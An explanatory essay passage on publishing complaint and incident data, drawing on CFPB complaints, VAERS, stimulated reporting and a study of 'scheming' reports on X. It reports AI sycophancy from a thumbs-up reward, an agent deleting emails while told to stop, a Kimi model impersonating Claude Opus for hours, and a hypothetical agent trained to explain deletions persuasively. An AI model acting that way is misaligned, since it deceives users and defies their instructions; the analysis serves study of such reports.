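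The unverified complaints were still informative. Dou and Roh found that banks with more mortgage complaints in 2013 faced more enforcement actions and paid larger settlements over the next five years. These banks also scored lower in a *Consumer Reports* satisfaction survey. This supports publishing complaint rates, though it does not prove that any particular complaint was true.

The bureau still collects complaints and passes them to companies. Mondaq's *Consumer Complaint Narratives, Controversial From The Start* (2026) expects the categories, volumes and company responses to remain public. The CFPB has moved the old accounts to its public-records reading room, but it no longer lets consumers agree to publication. ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* points out that a future administration therefore could not publish what people are writing now. Scott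 Pluta, who used to run the bureau's complaints office and now works on AI deployment, opposed the change in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026).

### How companies can improve the figure without fixing the fault

Publicity may achieve little if a company has nothing to fear from it. ProPublica (2026) found that the credit-reporting company Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025. By October 2025 its competitor TransUnion was granting relief about half as often as before. Both declines came while the CFPB was still publishing complaints. The companies say that many complaints are illegitimate and come from firms that charge people to challenge their credit records, which could explain part of the decline. But consumers can't switch to another credit bureau, because lenders decide which ones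 to use. The CFPB had also become much less aggressive, and its leaders had tried to dismiss about 90 per cent of its staff.

A company can also discourage people from reporting. Clauses that forbade customers to post critical reviews became common enough that Congress banned them from standard consumer contracts in 2016. That ban generally wouldn't cover a contract that a hospital negotiates with its supplier. The supplier might offer a discount to hospitals that send complaints only to its own helpdesk, and the non-profit's count would then fall even if the agent deleted as many rotas as before.

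Disputes over definitions can have the same effect. Suppose the supplier proves that 20 of the 32 deleted rotas were still in a backup, and asks the non-profit to call them "temporarily unavailable". This is reasonable, since a rota that someone can restore in a minute does less harm. But if the non-profit accepts the new definition without recalculating earlier months, deletions will appear to have fallen by more than 60 per cent. The non-profit should keep the original count and publish the number of restored rotas beside it.

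The hardest problem arises when a developer trains its system to get better feedback. OpenAI's April update gave the model an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company's early assessment was that this had contributed to the flattery. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check. Similarly, a supplier that trained its scheduling agent to attract fewer reports might get one that deletes fewer rotas, or one that explains the deletions more persuasively. Either change would lower the published count. The non-profit could tell which had happened by rerunning its old test cases on the new version and checking whether the files were still there.

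### How the public read vaccine reports

In early 2021, doctors began reporting myocarditis in patients who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Dai and colleagues recount that people first discussed this as a problem for vaccinated people in general, and that analysis of VAERS reports later helped show it mainly affected younger men. In 2022, Matthew Oster of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led an analysis of 1,991 reports, 1,626 of which met a medical definition of myocarditis. Based on those cases, the rate was highest in boys aged 16 and 17 after their second dose of the Pfizer vaccine, at about 106 cases per million doses, far above normal.

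In May 2021 the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine, or roughly 30 a day. The figure came from reports in VAERS, the US database of health problems reported after vaccination. Health workers had to report any death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever the cause, so the figure did not show how many deaths the vaccines had caused.

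Some people will die by coincidence soon after being vaccinated. About 0.9 per cent of Americans die each year, so in a random group of 100 million, about 17,000 die in any given week. By May 2021 more than 100 million Americans had received at least one dose. The 3,362 reported deaths were therefore well below what coincidence alone would produce, which suggests that many deaths after vaccination went unreported. The count alone could not show that the vaccines were killing people or that they were safe.

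VAERS carried warnings that a report does not prove a vaccine caused anything, but few people who hear a VAERS figure on television will have read them. The database also accepts reports before anyone verifies them. James Laidler, an American doctor, demonstrated this by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. Staff contacted him and removed the report with his permission.

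A better safeguard is to put a comparison next to the count, so anyone quoting the count sees both. For deleted rotas, the natural comparison is how many rotas hospital staff delete by accident. If the non-profit doesn't have that figure, it can at least write "32 reported deletions, number of users unknown" in the heading instead of in a note underneath.

### A fivefold rise in "scheming"

AI now has its own example of a count that is easy to misread. *Scheming in the wild*, by three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for AI misbehaviour in posts on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or shock, and included either a picture or a link to a chatbot conversation.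 They then narrowed the posts down in stages:

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Passed a quick check by a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Scored at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence by Claude Opus 4.6 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

To test the scoring, two people rated 52 of the posts. Claude's scores agreed with their consensus slightly better than the two people agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but people can also mistake a doctored screenshot for a real one. The researchers told Claude to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible transcripts, and they acknowledge some fakes may remain. A link to a conversation on the developer's own site is much harder to fake.

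The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the quick check increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general only 1.3-fold. More talk about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, and it is reasonable to conclude that people were posting convincing evidence of AI misbehaviour much more often.

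The rise in reports doesn't show that AI systems had become five times as likely to scheme. Several new models and a popular framework for running agents came out during those months. If, to use invented figures, people used agents three times as much and the share of failures they documented and posted rose by 63 per cent, the count would be 4.9 times as high even if agents misbehaved no more often per task. The researchers accept that their method cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme, but they also write that scheming-related incidents are "increasing sharply". Their evidence supports this only for reported incidents.

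The word "scheming" can also mislead. The 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a category that includes open disobedience as well as deception. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a Kimi model was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Only the second clearly involves concealment. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, and raising the threshold to 7 would leave 30.

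A fair headline would be "Reports on X of AI agents disobeying or deceiving users rose fivefold in five months." Newspapers will probably prefer something shorter, like "AI scheming up fivefold," which would mislead most readers. Operators should therefore put the accurate wording in the title of their release.

### What publicity does to later reports

Medicine regulators use the term *stimulated reporting* for a rise in reports caused by publicity. An extreme example began in New Zealand in 2007, when the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients and appearance but not its active ingredient. Regulators had received 14 reports of side effects in about 30 years. After alarming news coverage, they received more than 1,400 in 18 months, about 2,000 times the previous rate. Kate Faasse and colleagues later found that after television coverage, reports rose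 only for the symptoms it had mentioned.

Coverage may affect how a nurse describes the disappearance of a rota, but it can't persuade her that a rota has disappeared when it hasn't. If newspapers write about AI agents that lie, more nurses may choose "deception" from the form's menu for something they would previously have called an error. To check for this, the non-profit can have a reviewer classify a sample of reports from before and after the coverage, without seeing the dates or the categories the reporters chose.

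Some of the extra reports will be about real failures that people had not thought worth reporting. Dai and colleagues describe a study in which participants were unsure whether an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they did not know what had happened to other users. A hospital that lost a rota in March and blamed its own IT desk might recognise the problem only when it reads the non-profit's release in June, but its late report would still be useful.

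People can also learn from a published account what a convincing report looks like. Someone seeking attention can copy the account, and someone curious can provoke the same failure. The non-profit can make copies easier to spot by holding back one harmless but distinctive detail, as the police do to test confessions. Suppose it publishes that the agent deletes rotas, but not that this tends to happen when two staff share a surname. If later reporters mention a shared surname without being prompted, their reports are probably independent of the publication. Reports that omit it may still be true, because many people will not have noticed the pattern.

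It is less clear whether visible results encourage people to report, and Dai and colleagues list this as an open question. The nearest evidence is about people seeing action taken on reports, rather than seeing published statistics. FixMyStreet is a British website where people publicly report potholes and broken street lights. Fredrik Sjoberg, Jonathan Mellon and Tiago Peixoto found in 2017 that users were 57 per cent more likely to send a second report if someone had fixed the first problem. In a 2006 survey of Australian hospitals, about 60 per cent of doctors and nurses said that a lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting incidents. An operator could meet much of this need for feedback privately, by telling each reporter what happened to their report.

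Publishing consumers' accounts can't easily explain the recent growth in complaints to the CFPB, which had been publishing them since 2015. Common Dreams' *In Gift to Abusive Wall Street Firms* shows complaints doubling in each of the last two years, from 1.6 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which does not publish consumers' accounts, saw no similar surge, according to Mondaq, but people also complain to the CFPB because companies have to respond and may correct a credit record. Mondaq suggests AI tools as another possible cause. In June 2026 the CFPB tightened its complaint process, citing abuse and unprecedented volume, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

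### Four publication policies

Full publication lets outsiders find things that the operator never looked for. ProPublica's reporters used CFPB complaints to investigate a Wisconsin tribe's lending business, which charged some borrowers 600 per cent interest or more. A few months after they published, the tribe settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general, denying the allegations but agreeing to stop lending in the state and forgive outstanding loans there. Reporters also found complaints about the AI support system of Bilt, a financial technology company. A category such as "customer service" might have hidden what those complaints were about.

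The CFPB published an account only with the consumer's consent and after removing personal details. It gave the consumer's full five-digit postcode only if at least 20,000 people lived in that area. Otherwise it gave the first three digits, or no postcode at all if that wider area was also too small. Those rules would not protect the nurse from a manager who recognised her story, or from language models that can now identify people from ordinary phrases.

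Publishing only totals, as California will in its annual summary of AI incidents, protects reporters much better, and the mortgage research suggests that it may keep much of the benefit. Dou and Roh found their effects in a database that had no consumers' accounts. Readers mainly needed to know how many complaints each bank had in their area, which a table of counts could have shown if it named the banks. A total for the whole mortgage industry would not have helped anyone choose a lender. But outsiders can't check the operator's categories from totals, so they wouldn't know if the non-profit had filed thirty deletions under "user error".

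A delay before publication gives a company time to correct a false report or fix a real flaw. The CFPB, for example, gave companies 15 days to respond before it published a consumer's account. A delay also gives people time to withdraw their reports, and makes it harder to connect a publication with the day someone complained. But AI products can change in less than a month, so urgent warnings need a separate route from the monthly publication. If the non-profit had been collecting reports about ChatGPT's flattery and kept to its usual schedule, it would have published the April figures at the end of May, a month after OpenAI withdrew the update.

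Restricted access gives approved researchers whole transcripts, which they may need to distinguish a misunderstood instruction from a deliberate deception. Totals and heavily edited accounts don't allow that. But researchers depend on what the operator chooses to give them. In 2021 Facebook apologised to a group of academics after supplying data that left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed the error because the data did not match a report Facebook had published. Without that public report, the academics might never have discovered the omission.

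That episode is a good reason to combine the policies. The non-profit can publish totals every month, release individual accounts only after checking them, and let researchers verify the totals by examining the transcripts on its own system. It should also keep asking each reporter for permission to publish, even in years when it plans to publish only totals, because if it later decides that it needs the accounts, it will already have deleted the reporters' email addresses.
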